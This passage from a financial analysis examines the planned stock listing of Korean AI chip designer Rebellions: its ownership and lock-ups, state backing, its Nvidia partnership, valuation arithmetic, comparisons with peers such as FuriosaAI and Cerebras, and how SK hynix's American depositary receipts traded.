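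Other corporate owners have interests that could conflict. Samsung would lose wafer orders if Rebellions moved its next chip to another manufacturer. Samsung and SK hynix both make high-bandwidth memory, and Rebellions would like them to compete for its orders. KT competes with SK Telecom in telecoms and data centres, and may hesitate to rely on a supplier in which its rival has more influence. None of these companies can dictate to Rebellions, but the board will have to make decisions that help one shareholder at another's expense.

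Venture funds usually have to return money to their own investors after a set number of years, so the listing is their chance to sell.

### Control and share sales after the listing

After the IPO, Park and Oh will probably have less than 14 percent of the votes. That can be enough to run a company while other shareholders are content, because small shareholders often don't vote. But the founders couldn't win a serious dispute without help from SK, the state or several funds.

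Large shareholders will find it easier to block a change than to impose one. Under Korean law, a merger needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If holders of 70 percent of the shares vote, anyone with more than 23.3 percent of the company can stop it. On the upper estimates in the table, the SK companies would hold slightly less than that, but they could block a merger together with the state investors. This matters to anyone who buys shares in the hope that a foreign company will pay a high price for Rebellions.

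A hostile buyer could still collect shares on the market, since so many belong to financial investors who would sell at a good price. The founders could guard against this by asking friendly shareholders to agree in writing to vote with them. The Korea Exchange's examiners may well ask what would keep Park in charge. Investors should check how long any such agreement lasts and what happens when it ends.

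Scattered ownership also makes lock-ups more important. A lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a period after the listing. Exchange rules restrict the largest shareholder and people connected to it most tightly, and in many Korean companies they own most of the shares. At Rebellions, locking up the founders' shares would leave about 86 percent of the company unaffected, including the 10 percent sold to the public. How much of that 86 percent is free to trade will depend on the rules for recent investors and on what the other existing shareholders promise the underwriters.

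If half of the shares not held by the founders or sold in the IPO had no lock-up, their owners could sell about 38 percent of the company from the first day, nearly four times the amount sold in the IPO. They wouldn't all sell at once, but new buyers would know that they could, and that alone can hold the price down. If every lock-up ended on the same day, the problem would move to that day. A gradual release over a year or more would be better for public investors.

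In 2024 the main shareholders on both sides of the merger agreed not to sell their shares for "a certain period" without the other side's consent, and this restriction may still apply. The companies didn't announce how long the period was, and by the first half of 2027 about two and a half years will have passed since the merger. The registration statement should make clear whether the agreement has expired.

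### The argument over a national champion

Park told Gordon that "AI requires huge capital and huge talent", so the government chose to support one company instead of letting several compete. There is a sound economic argument for this. Research is Rebellions' largest cost, and designing the same chip would have cost about as much if the company had sold ten times as many. Two Korean companies designing similar chips each pay this cost and compete for the same engineers. SK Telecom and Rebellions made a similar argument when they proposed the merger in June 2024, saying it would create a company that could represent Korea in the global market.

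The government also wants sovereign AI in case foreign suppliers or governments cut off access. Gordon cites a Stanford count of "notable AI models" that puts Korea third with eight, behind the United States with 59 and China with 35. But Korean models depend on foreign equipment. SK Telecom's technology chief, Jung Suk-geun, said in November that many Korean AI services still use servers abroad.

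But protected chips may be worse or more expensive. Gordon warns that sovereign AI programmes may produce less capable and less efficient technology. If Korean companies feel obliged to use it, they will pay more per token than foreign competitors, and Rebellions will face less pressure to improve.

Supporters can reply that a country may reasonably pay extra for security, as people do for insurance. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the scale. Suppose Rebellions' chips cost 20 percent more than the H200's $1.21 an hour for the same work. The extra cost of SK Telecom's 320 cards would be about $700,000 a year, which is trivial for a national policy. For 260,000 chips, the number Nvidia is to supply, it would be about $550 million a year. The policy is cheap while Korea is testing the chips, but could become very expensive if the country came to depend on them before they were competitive.

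The insurance would also have to work in an emergency. Rebellions has an advantage here over chip designers in most other countries, because Samsung can make its chips and Korean companies can supply the memory. Many governments could pay for a chip design, but few have both industries at home.

The policy's record on speed is weaker. In August 2024, SK Telecom and Rebellions called the next two years or so a "golden time" for Korea to get ahead in AI chips, and Rebellions planned to launch its Rebel chip by the end of that year. Two years later, SK Telecom was still negotiating its first order. But the National Growth Fund only invested in March 2026, so its money can't have caused the delay or done much to shorten it.

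A second objection is that the government is putting too much public money into one company. If Rebellions chooses the wrong design, taxpayers lose their investment and Korea may have neglected a better competitor. But the official plan is broader than Park describes. According to SK텔레콤's *SKT-과기부, 국산 NPU 활용 현장 점검* (2026), the government promised in March 50 trillion won for AI and chips over five years, including 10 trillion in 2026, and set a target of five Korean AI chip companies worth at least $1 billion by 2030. The National Growth Fund's stake in Rebellions cost 2.5 percent of the 2026 amount, so the government can still afford to support FuriosaAI and others.

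The objection is stronger when applied to customers. Korea has few large data centre operators, and each can test only a limited number of new chips. If officials asked both SK Telecom and KT to buy from Rebellions, as Park says, its competitors will find it harder to get a first large customer, however much money they can raise. The government could reduce this problem by letting every Korean supplier compete for public orders on measured cost and performance.

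State ownership could both help and hurt people who buy the shares. The government is less likely to let Rebellions run out of money, and it can help the company find customers. But it may also want cheap chips for public services or object to a profitable sale to foreigners. The fund is supposed to invest for the long term, so it will probably keep its shares for some time. A new government could change any of this.

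### Nvidia's talks with Rebellions

On 21 August 2026, Bloomberg reported the talks between Huang and Park, who had met that week. Its unnamed sources warned that the talks might not lead to any partnership, investment or acquisition. Nvidia didn't answer Bloomberg's questions, and Rebellions declined to comment.

Nvidia could easily have afforded Rebellions. It was worth about $5.2 trillion at the time, more than 2,000 times Rebellions' March valuation. Dina thought a deal might not be a takeover, because Nvidia had made three deals in the previous year in which it paid for access to a company's designs and hired its people. In the first, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence from Groq, an American designer of inference chips. Groq was worth only $3.5 billion afterwards.

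After a deal like that, Rebellions' shareholders would still own the company, which would receive the licence fee, but many of the engineers who might design its next chip would be working for Nvidia. Unless the company paid the fee out to shareholders, they would have to trust the remaining managers to use it well.

A week after Bloomberg's story, industry sources told 전 that Nvidia was unlikely to buy Rebellions. They gave these reasons:

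- **Too many owners.** Dozens of investors would have to agree to a complete sale, and no founder had a large enough stake to lead one.
- **Government policy.** The state had invested public money to reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia, so it would hardly let Nvidia buy the company.
- **Little need.** Nvidia already had Groq's inference technology. One source said that Nvidia had acquired Groq, although Dina describes the deal as a licence.

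The second reason is the most convincing, because the state owns part of Rebellions and may also be able to block a transfer of strategic technology. Having many owners would slow a sale, but most financial investors would welcome a high enough offer. The number of owners would be less of an obstacle to a licence, since Nvidia wouldn't need to buy out every shareholder. Even if Nvidia doesn't need a second design, it is rich enough that it might buy one simply to keep it from competitors.

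The sources have been right so far, as the agreement the companies announced in November covered only technology. The Korea Times reported that Nvidia announced plans the same day to invest in four other Korean startups, Point2 Technology, Motif Technologies, RLWRLD and Upstage. Nvidia could still invest in Rebellions, but doing so while the Korea Exchange is reviewing Rebellions' application would be risky.

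### What NVLink Fusion connects

Nvidia sells racks in which many GPUs work together as one large computer. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and through switches that let any chip reach any other. Rebellions plans to use NVLink Fusion to connect the R200 to this system and build it into MGX, Nvidia's standard rack design.

Nvidia provides the connections and the system design, Rebellions develops the chip, and SK Telecom combines everything and runs it in its data centres, according to 안 and colleagues. SK Telecom wants to run its own A.X K2 and other Korean models on the system.

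The companies haven't explained how the GPUs and NPUs would share the work. GPUs could plausibly handle prefill and NPUs decoding, but the GPU would then have to send the user's cache to the NPU. For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache for a 120,000-token conversation would be about 20 GB. The Rebel100's present connections would take about 0.16 seconds to transfer it, assuming that half their total capacity runs in each direction. Links as fast as those on Nvidia's B200 would take about 0.02 seconds. With thousands of users, the difference would affect how many chips a data centre needs.

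Fast links would also help several R200s run one large model together, which may be the greater benefit.

Developing such links alone would be expensive for Rebellions. Park estimated copying Nvidia's connections, switches and racks would take three to four years and an enormous amount of capital. Jesse Clayton, who markets Nvidia's AI infrastructure, said making the chip is only a very small part of building such a system. He has an interest in saying so, but Rebellions' difficulty in tuning its Rebel100 servers supports the point.

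The companies made few firm commitments. In announcing the memorandum, NVIDIA wrote only that Rebellions "plans to adopt" NVLink Fusion and that SK Telecom "plans to deploy" the systems. The companies announced no quantities, prices or delivery dates. *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* (de Looper, 2026) points out that they haven't disclosed the R200's specifications either. The announcement doesn't justify adding R200 revenue to a 2027 sales forecast.

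### Whether Rebellions is still independent of Nvidia

The agreement leaves Rebellions' ownership unchanged, but it makes the company's next product more dependent on Nvidia. Customers for the combined system will have to buy Nvidia's GPUs and connecting equipment as well as Rebellions' NPUs. If the United States restricted exports or Nvidia changed its terms, Korea couldn't expand the system with Korean parts alone. Nvidia also competes with Rebellions in inference and could favour its own chips in later versions of its racks.

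Park thinks Korea can have sovereign AI without making everything itself, as long as Korean companies supply essential parts and control the data and infrastructure. This is a sensible aim for a country that can't replace Nvidia soon. It is also much more modest than the aim the industry sources described in August, when they said the government was supporting Korean chips to escape dependence on Nvidia.

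The deal probably still improves Rebellions' business prospects, because it gives the company a way to reach Nvidia's customers and lets it spend its money on the processor instead of the rack. Nvidia gains too, because some customers who might have left its platform will stay on it. If the licence lets Nvidia charge a high fee for each R200 or end the agreement at short notice, most of the benefit could go to Nvidia.

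In April 2026 Rebellions also signed a memorandum with Arm and SK Telecom to develop servers that combine Arm's new processor with Rebellions' cards, as described in SK텔레콤's *SKT, 'CPU+NPU' AI 서버 설루션 개발* (2026). SK Telecom planned to test these servers in its data centres. Arm is also a foreign company, and this agreement is no firmer than the one with Nvidia, but it would let customers run Rebellions' chips without Nvidia's GPUs. The Rebel100 servers that SK Telecom has already installed don't depend on NVLink either. If Rebellions sells the R200 in both kinds of server, it can use Nvidia's platform without having to accept whatever terms Nvidia offers.

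## Setting a price for the shares

Rebellions has no profits, so its underwriters will have to base the share price on profits they expect it to make years from now. Private investors valued the company at 3.4 trillion won in March. To justify that valuation, the underwriters would need to forecast a yearly profit several times its 2025 revenue. The price will also depend on what investors are paying for other AI chip companies in spring 2027, and shares in several of them fell sharply in autumn 2026.

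### How underwriters price a company without profits

Investors often compare companies by their price-to-earnings ratio, which is a company's market value divided by its yearly net profit. A company worth 3 trillion won that earns 100 billion won a year has a ratio of 30. A company that loses money has no meaningful ratio, so Korean underwriters usually forecast its profit for a later year and work back to the present:

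1. They forecast net profit for a year that is typically two or three years away.
2. They discount that profit to today, because it will arrive late and may not arrive at all. At 25 percent a year, 100 won of profit three years away counts as 51 won now (100 ÷ 1.25³).
3. They choose listed companies in a similar business and multiply the discounted profit by those companies' average price-to-earnings ratio.
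4. They divide the result by the number of shares, including the new ones and any that holders of options or convertible shares can claim.
5. They subtract an IPO discount, often 20 to 40 percent, to give buyers a reason to take a chance on an unfamiliar share. Applying a larger and a smaller discount produces a price range.

As a formula, for the company as a whole:

*value at the offer price = future profit ÷ (1 + yearly discount)^years × price-to-earnings ratio × (1 − IPO discount)*

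Institutions then bid, and the final price can fall outside the range. Some bidders plan to sell on the first day, so a high price doesn't necessarily mean that the bidders believe the forecast. Korean institutions can promise to hold their shares for 15 days to six months in return for a better chance of getting them. The proportion that makes this promise is a better sign of confidence than the price.

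The underwriters use their own judgement at nearly every step, and they normally earn a percentage of the money an offering raises. Their choice of comparable companies matters most. Few listed companies resemble Rebellions, and most of those lose money, so the underwriters may have to use profitable giants such as Nvidia. Rebellions has a much weaker hold on its customers than Nvidia does. The forecast can also be badly wrong, as Fadu's was. A buyer can calculate how much profit Rebellions would need to earn to justify the asking price, rather than argue over each assumption.

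### Working backwards from 3.4 trillion won

Suppose the comparable companies have a price-to-earnings ratio of 30 and the underwriters discount by 25 percent a year for three years. These numbers are illustrative, because Rebellions' banks haven't published theirs. Dividing 3.4 trillion won by 30 gives 113 billion won of profit in today's terms. Multiplying that by 1.25³ gives about 221 billion won of net profit in the third year, which would be around 2030 for a listing in mid-2027. Rebellions' total revenue in 2025 was about a seventh of that profit.

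The table shows the profit needed in the third year under other assumptions, in billions of won.

| Yearly discount | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 259 | 172 | 129 |
| 25% | 332 | 221 | 166 |
| 35% | 418 | 279 | 209 |

Even the most generous combination requires a profit four times 2025 revenue. The ratio of 40 is also generous, because investors pay 40 times earnings for a company whose profits they expect to keep growing quickly. Using it for 2030 assumes that Rebellions will still have years of fast growth ahead.

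The table leaves out new shares and the IPO discount, both of which raise the profit needed. If new shares make up 10 percent of the company after the IPO, the whole company must be worth 3.78 trillion won for the existing shares to keep their March value. That raises the profit needed in the central case from 221 billion won to 246 billion. If the underwriters then apply a 25 percent IPO discount, they have to forecast a profit of 328 billion won, about ten times 2025 revenue.

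To make a profit of 221 billion won, Rebellions would have to sell about 1,700 eight-card servers a year. This again assumes that it sells each server for 400 million won and keeps half, and that research still costs 120 billion won a year. It ignores tax and other costs. SK Telecom has installed 40 of these servers. If research spending doubles, which is likely for a company that wants to double its staff and design the R200, Rebellions would have to sell about 2,300 a year.

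Selling 1,700 servers would bring in about 680 billion won, 21 times Rebellions' 2025 revenue. To reach that by 2030, the company would have to grow its revenue by 84 percent every year. That rate isn't absurd, since its revenue tripled in 2025, but it tripled from only 10 billion won, through extra orders from friendly customers. In 2030 alone, it would have to add more than 300 billion won in sales.

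Underwriters can also value the company on a multiple of sales instead of profit. At ten times sales, with the same 25 percent discount, Rebellions would need 664 billion won of revenue in the third year, nearly the same as in the server example. This method is simpler, but it leaves an assumption about profit unstated. For ten times sales to equal 30 times earnings, Rebellions would have to keep a third of its revenue as net profit, which is a lot for a company that buys its memory and manufacturing from much larger firms.

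### Comparison with FuriosaAI and DEEPX

Rebellions is the cheapest of the three Korean startups by the simplest measure. The table uses the March valuation for Rebellions and 박's July figures for the other two.

| | Valuation | 2025 revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 3.4 trillion won | 32.0 billion won | 106 |
| FuriosaAI | 3.4 trillion won | 5.7 billion won | About 600 |
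| DEEPX | 2.85 trillion won | 3.3 billion won | About 860 |

박 values Rebellions at only about 3 trillion won, which would make its ratio 94. The article doesn't explain the difference. Subtracting the 640 billion won that investors put in from 3.4 trillion leaves 2.76 trillion, so 박's figure may be a rounded value from before the investment.

FuriosaAI has since sold $620 million of shares, in October 2026, at a valuation of $2.9 billion, about four times its previous one (Dina, 2026, *FuriosaAI Series D*). Rebellions' valuation is still $2.3 billion, the figure that 황 gave in July and Gordon in November, because nobody has set a new price since March. FuriosaAI now looks 26 percent more valuable than Rebellions, although in July the two had the same value in won.

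A stronger won may explain part of this gap. Rebellions' March figures imply about 1,480 won to the dollar, and if the won had strengthened by October, the same valuation in won would convert to more dollars. But the dollar would have had to fall to about 1,170 won to explain the whole gap, so investors probably also paid more for FuriosaAI than 박 expected. At the March rate, $2.9 billion is 4.3 trillion won, or about 750 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue.

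All these ratios use old sales figures, which matters a great deal for companies that have only just started mass production. FuriosaAI began mass-producing RNGD, its current inference chip, in January 2026. It plans to ship 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). If it sold 20,000 cards at an assumed price of 10 million won each, its 2026 revenue would be 200 billion won, and its October valuation would be about 21 times sales. To match that ratio, Rebellions would need 2026 revenue of about 160 billion won, five times its 2025 figure.

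Rebellions could stop looking cheap when it and FuriosaAI publish their 2026 accounts. This doesn't prove that FuriosaAI is the better bargain, because its 20,000 cards are a target for the year and the price is a guess. The target is over 60 times the 320 cards that SK Telecom has installed, though each FuriosaAI card has a third of the Rebel100's memory and should cost much less.

### Listing early or waiting

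FuriosaAI and DEEPX are raising private money before they list. FuriosaAI planned to spend the money on mass production and a third-generation chip, and DEEPX was seeking 300 to 350 billion won. An unnamed person in the investment industry told 박 that AI chips take a long time to go from development through customer testing to revenue, so companies expect a higher valuation if they wait to list until they have results.

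In the pricing formula, that higher valuation would come from discounting the forecast profit over one year less. If the underwriters forecast 221 billion won of profit for 2030 and the company waits a year, the same forecast supports a valuation of 4.25 trillion won instead of 3.4 trillion. But if the forecast profit slips to 2031, waiting would not raise the valuation.

Rebellions can wait to list, since the money it raised in March would cover several years of losses at the 2025 rate. A later listing would let investors see whether SK Telecom orders more chips after testing the first 40 servers. If Rebellions lists in the second quarter of 2027, investors may see a good first year of Rebel100 sales but not know whether customers will order again.

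There are also good reasons to list early. Rebellions would be the only one of the three listed until late 2028, so investors who wanted shares in a Korean designer of data centre AI chips would have few alternatives. The Rebel100 is already competing with newer Nvidia products and will look older each year. Customers who expect to use a server for five years want to know that its supplier will survive, and published accounts and more cash could reassure them, particularly those abroad.

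Delay may also upset existing investors. Private investors in Korea often negotiate the right to get their money back if a company doesn't list by a set date. Rebellions hasn't said whether the March investors have such a deadline. If they do, the company has less freedom to wait than its cash alone would allow.

The argument for waiting looks stronger while the sales evidence is this thin, unless the 2026 accounts turn out to be very good. Rebellions doesn't have to sell shares in a bad market to survive. If it lists at a price far below March's, buyers should ask what it urgently needs the money for.

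### How listed AI chip companies have fared

Cerebras is the most useful recent example because it listed in 2026 and has since had to report results to public shareholders. The American company makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and competes with Nvidia in inference.

| Cerebras shares | Price | Change from the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $185 | |
| High on the first day of trading | About $390 | +110% |
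| Close on 11 November 2026 | About $102 | −45% |
| Close on 20 November 2026 | $82.67 | −55% |

The figures for the first day and 11 November come from percentages in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026), and the last price comes from Earnings Feed's *CBRS*. Anyone who bought at the first-day high had lost almost four-fifths of their money by 20 November. Investors who bought at the offer price had lost more than half, so the first-day jump helped only those who sold quickly.

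Cerebras' shares fell after it published its first results as a listed company, as Wheatley reported in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026). In November the company raised its sales forecast for the year and announced an unexpected profit, and the shares rose about 17 percent on 13 November, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). A week later they were about 19 percent below their price before the results.

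24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) describes the same results as a loss of 67 cents a share, against the 14 cents that analysts expected. Both accounts can be right, because the profit was presumably an adjusted figure that left out costs such as the $155 million of shares Cerebras gave its staff in the quarter. Rebellions may publish adjusted figures too. Leaving out a paper loss on convertible shares is reasonable, but paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

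Cerebras, like Rebellions, has a customer whose financial interest in the company may influence what it buys. Cerebras gave the customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and subtracted $36 million from its quarterly revenue to account for them. That deduction shows what it cost to win the customer. SK Telecom got its Rebellions shares through a merger, not as a reward for orders, so no similar deduction will show how much its ownership influences its purchases.

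Cerebras expects $940 million to $960 million of revenue in 2026, about 44 times Rebellions' 2025 revenue. Its third-quarter revenue grew by 55 percent in a year to $211 million, but its hardware sales shrank by 29 percent. Two-thirds of its revenue now comes from cloud and other services, in which customers pay to use its chips over the internet. SK Telecom plans to run that kind of business using Rebellions' chips and would collect the revenue, while Rebellions would sell the hardware. Cerebras' growth therefore does little to justify a high price for Rebellions' shares. Cerebras' falling share price also shows that fast sales growth doesn't protect investors who paid too much.

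The first-day gains of the Chinese listings look far more encouraging. Moore Threads and MetaX, both GPU designers, listed on Shanghai's STAR Market in December 2025. Moore Threads sold its shares at 114.28 yuan, and they closed about 425 percent higher on the first day. MetaX sold its shares at 104.66 yuan, and they closed almost 700 percent higher. Biren, another Chinese GPU designer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$19.60, and its shares rose about 76 percent on the first day.

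Rebellions couldn't match the two Shanghai results even with the same demand, because the Korea Exchange caps the first-day price at 400 percent of the offer price, a gain of 300 percent. More importantly, American export controls and Beijing's policy limit Nvidia's sales in China, so Chinese chip designers have customers who can't easily buy from Nvidia, whereas Rebellions' customers can. Biren is a somewhat better comparison because foreign investors can trade freely in Hong Kong, but it also benefits from the restrictions on Nvidia.

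First-day gains of this size also mean that a company sold its shares too cheaply. If investors will pay five times the offer price that day, the company could have raised the same money by selling far fewer new shares. Rebellions' existing owners would want only a small first-day rise, enough to keep new investors happy.

### The offerings investors turned down

By September 2026, SoftBank's energy business and the nuclear company Holtec had postponed their AI-related listings after investors balked, as Goswami noted in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (2026), citing The New York Times. The leading AI companies' shares were still holding up, and SoftBank was finding plenty of buyers for risky bonds to fund its investment in OpenAI. The weakness was in smaller deals that depended less directly on AI spending.

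In October, Firmus, an Australian data centre operator that Nvidia part-owns, dropped a $5 billion IPO after lukewarm demand. Private investors had valued it at $10.5 billion at the start of August, and two months later it sought a valuation of $30.6 billion in the IPO (Murdoch and Chen, 2026, *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*). It had two data centres running and five more at an early stage. Firmus blamed market conditions and said the terms on offer undervalued it, but nearly tripling its valuation in two months would have been hard to justify in any market.

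AirTrunk, a data centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, then put off a Singapore offering of about $1.5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026). It hoped to complete the listing by early 2027. The news came on 13 October, when falling chip stocks pulled Asian share prices to their lowest in more than two months. By 11 November even Nvidia had dropped 29 percent from its October peak, so the weakness had spread beyond small companies.

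These companies run data centres or supply them with power, so they aren't close comparisons for a chip designer. They borrow heavily, so higher interest rates hurt them more than they would hurt Rebellions. But data centre operators also buy AI chips. If they can't raise money, they'll build more slowly and buy fewer chips, including Rebellions'.

Falling share prices at comparable companies also lower the valuation that the pricing formula produces. If those companies had a price-to-earnings ratio of 30 in October and their shares then fell by 29 percent while their profits stayed the same, the ratio would drop to about 21. The same forecast for Rebellions would then support a valuation of 2.4 trillion won instead of 3.4 trillion.

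FuriosaAI still raised $620 million in late October, so private money was still available. Private investors can accept a high valuation because they often get protection that the public doesn't. Shares that carry a right to repayment, or that are paid out first when a company is sold, are worth more than ordinary shares. A headline valuation is usually the price of these better shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Public buyers will get ordinary shares, so they have good reason to pay less than the March price even if they agree with the March investors about the company's prospects.

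### How new shares and lock-ups affect a buyer

Suppose Rebellions has 100 million shares worth 34,000 won each and sells 10 million new ones at that price. The company's value rises by what the new buyers pay, so each share is still worth 34,000 won and existing holders lose nothing.

Shareholders lose when the company sells shares below the market price. If employees hold options on 5 million shares at 10,000 won each and use them, the company receives 50 billion won but has to divide its value among 115 million shares. Each is then worth about 32,960 won, 3 percent less than the buyer paid.

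Later fundraising can have a bigger effect on what a buyer eventually earns. Chip designers often need more money for the next product. Suppose Rebellions' share price halves to 17,000 won and it raises another 340 billion won by issuing 20 million shares. The table shows how much of a 221 billion won yearly profit would then belong to somebody who bought 1,000 shares in the IPO for 34 million won.

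| | Total shares | Profit belonging to 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| After the IPO | 110 million | 2.01 million won |
| After employees use their options | 115 million | 1.92 million won |
| After a second sale at half the price | 135 million | 1.64 million won |

The buyer's part of the profit falls by 18 percent, so the company would have to use the extra money to raise profits by about 23 percent to make up for it.

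Some Korean startups promise private investors extra shares if the IPO price is lower than the price they paid. Such a term would hurt people who buy Rebellions shares in the IPO particularly badly. In this example, the March investors paid 640 billion won for 18.8 million shares, at 34,000 won each. If they had full protection and the IPO price were 20,000 won, they would be entitled to 32 million shares, and Rebellions would have to give them the other 13.2 million for free. Rebellions hasn't disclosed whether the March deal includes such a term, but the registration statement should explain how the investors' shares convert. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a low offer price makes the shares cheap.

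Lock-ups determine when existing shares can be sold, and so how many may reach the market at once. Suppose a lock-up ends on 20 percent of the company and all the holders want to sell. At 34,000 won a share, their stake would be worth about 750 billion won. If Rebellions' shares traded at the Kospi's average daily rate for the first half of 2025, 0.4 percent of market value, the stake would equal 50 days of normal trading. At the Kosdaq's 1.7 percent, it would equal about 12 days. Large holders often sell a block privately to a fund instead, but they usually have to accept a lower price, and other investors notice.

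Early investors may also keep selling at prices that would mean a loss for IPO buyers. At 20,000 won, an investor who bought at 5,000 won has quadrupled their money, while one who paid 34,000 won in the IPO has lost 41 percent. The registration statement will show how many shares become free to trade after one month, three months, six months and a year. If many cheaply bought shares become free to trade soon after the listing, a cautious buyer may do better to wait for that date than to subscribe.

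## Selling shares in the United States afterwards

Park raised the possibility of an American listing in July, telling Reuters that after listing in Korea, Rebellions could use ADRs, as SK hynix was about to do. 황 noted that market conditions could change whether Rebellions goes ahead. By early December 2026 the company had announced no date, amount or American exchange.

### How a depositary receipt works

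ADRs work as follows:

1. The company, or an investor who already owns its shares, deposits ordinary shares with a custodian in Korea.
2. The custodian holds them for an American bank, called the depositary, which issues receipts against them. One receipt can stand for one share, several shares or a fraction of a share.
3. The receipts trade in dollars.
4. When the company pays a dividend in won, the depositary converts it to dollars, deducts its fees and pays the rest to the holders.
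5. A holder can return receipts to the depositary, which cancels them and releases the shares in Korea.

SK hynix's depositary is Citibank, and each receipt represents a tenth of a share. Citibank can charge up to five cents to issue or cancel a receipt, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). Under Korean law the depositary is the shareholder, so receipt holders must vote by sending it instructions, and they may not get the voting materials in time. A holder who opposes a merger and wants the company to buy them out must first exchange the receipts for shares.

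The price at which an ADR matches the Korean share is:

*matching ADR price = Korean share price × shares per ADR ÷ won per dollar*

Suppose Rebellions' shares trade at 34,000 won in Korea, a dollar costs 1,500 won and each ADR represents one share. The equivalent ADR price is $22.67. If the won weakens to 1,600 per dollar and the Korean share price stays the same, the equivalent ADR price falls to $21.25.

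Traders normally keep the two prices close. If the ADR rises to $25, a trader can buy a share in Korea for $22.67, deposit it, pay five cents for an ADR and sell the ADR for a profit of $2.28. If the ADR falls to $20, a trader can buy it, pay five cents to cancel it and sell the share in Korea for a profit of $2.62. Either trade narrows the gap, and traders repeat it until the gap no longer covers their costs.

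In Korea, holders can convert any number of ADRs into shares, but they can convert shares into ADRs only up to a limit that the company sets. In an example from the Korea Securities Depository, which handles these transfers, the limit is 1 million shares and ADRs have already been issued against 900,000, so investors can convert only another 100,000 (赵, *美股溢价飞天！海力士的“美股-韩股”套利交易最早要到7月29日，且散户无法参与*). Once the limit is reached, traders can still correct an ADR price that is too low by converting ADRs into shares, but they can't create new ADRs to bring down a price that is too high.

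### Trading existing shares or raising new money

A company can set up ADRs without selling any new shares. The simplest kind trades outside the main exchanges, and a bank can create it without the company's involvement. SK hynix had ADRs like this before July 2026, and Fortune (2026) described them as hard to trade because they had so few buyers and sellers.

| | Traded off-exchange | Listed, existing shares only | Listed, with a sale of new shares |
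|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the company | None | None | Yes |
| US registration | Form F-6, for the receipts | Form F-6, and Form 20-F for the company | Form F-6, and a full prospectus on Form F-1 |
| Yearly reporting | Usually the company's home reports, in English | Form 20-F | Form 20-F |

Form 20-F is a foreign company's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, and is due within four months of the end of the financial year. The company must also file important news that it publishes in Korea and, from its second annual report, assess its own financial controls.

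Selling new shares through ADRs also means more work in Korea. SK hynix had to file a separate registration statement with the Financial Services Commission, although it offered no ADRs to Korean investors. Korean rules generally stopped it from pricing the new shares more than 10 percent below their recent average price in Seoul. If American buyers wanted a bigger discount, Rebellions might have to postpone the sale.

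### How SK hynix's sale went

SK hynix disclosed in December 2025 that it was considering an American listing, and filed a confidential draft with the SEC on 24 March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Accelerates U.S. Listing... Evolving from K-Memory to Global AI Company*. SK hynix began trading on Nasdaq on 10 July, 108 days after that filing.

In June SK Hynix hoped to raise up to 45.45 trillion won, as The Standard reported in *South Korea's SK Hynix says to raise up to US$29 bln*. By early July the target was 43 trillion won, and the company finally raised $26.5 billion, or about 40 trillion won (The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026)). The number of new shares stayed at 17.79 million. The amount shrank because the Seoul share price fell, including by almost 10 percent between 3 and 9 July.

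Investors still asked for more than seven times the ADRs on offer, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's memory chipmaker makes debut on Nasdaq, riding U.S. AI frenzy* (2026). Three investment firms had said they might buy up to $7 billion between them, about a quarter of the total. The ADRs rose 12.8 percent on the first day, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix rises nearly 13% in debut on Wall Street* (2026). That gave the buyers a paper gain of about $3.4 billion.

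The Seoul shares did much worse, falling 15 percent the following Monday as enthusiasm for the listing faded and investors worried that the AI boom was near its peak, according to Lee (2026), in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*. After that article came out on the afternoon of 14 July in Korea, the ADRs jumped 27 percent in New York later that day, and their premium over the Seoul shares widened to 51 percent.

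| Date in 2026 | How much more the ADR cost than the same stake in Seoul |
|---|---|
| 9 July, at the offer price | 3 to 5% |
| 14 July | 51% |
| 22 July | 33% |
| Mid-October | About 45% |
| 10 November | 49% |

The first figure depends on the exchange rate used. SK hynix's *Prospectus* (2026) gives a Seoul price of 2,186,000 won and a rate of 1,538.05 won to the dollar, so a tenth of a share was worth $142.13, and the $149 offer price was 4.8 percent higher. Financial News' *TSMC 사례처럼…하이닉스 ADR, '역김치 프리미엄' 형성되나* (2026) put the difference at about 3 percent.

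The premium has lasted because SK hynix set its conversion limit at 17.79 million shares, the same number it had just issued. The limit was therefore full from the start, and the depository's chief executive confirmed that nobody could convert Seoul shares into ADRs until some ADR holders converted theirs back (赵, in *转换额度耗尽！SK海力士ADR套利窗口关闭，此前价差一度高达51%*). Few holders would want to, because at a premium of 49 percent they would receive Korean shares worth a third less than their ADRs.

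Some investors also widened the gap. UBS had suggested buying the ADRs and betting against the Seoul shares. Lee (2026) reported in *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home* that Korean retail investors bought ADRs in New York, hoping for bigger gains there, although the same shares cost less at home. Analysts saw little economic reason to do this. Those buyers would lose about a third of their money if the premium disappeared and the Seoul price didn't move.

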